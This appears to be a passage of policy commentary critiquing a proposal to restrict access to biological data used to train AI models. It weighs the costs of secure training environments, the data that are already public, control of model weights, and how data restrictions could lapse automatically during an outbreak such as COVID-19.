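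Such an environment would be expensive, because it would need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one so that small laboratories can comply. The precedents they cite, including OpenSAFELY, show that researchers can analyse health records in a secure environment, but not that anyone can train large models in one.

The proposal does nothing about data that are already public, which include a great many viral genomes. It would also do little about general language models, which learn biology from textbooks and papers. And it can't make a finished model safer once the weights have been released. If a dangerous model already exists, controlling its weights is the only option left, and there is a strong case for keeping them on a host's system.

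The levels could also be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs experimental results, such as measurements of how well a virus infects cells, to learn the most worrying things. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, most of which are already public, restricting experimental results won't help much.

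*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science*, recommends that expert panels be able to lift the restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that a panel probably could not have acted quickly enough in 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response, and vaccine designers were using the early data within weeks. A panel would have had to judge the outbreak serious before anyone knew whether it was. It would be safer to write the exception in advance, so that restrictions on a virus lapse automatically once doctors confirm that it is spreading between people. The panel would then have to meet only if it wanted to reinstate them.
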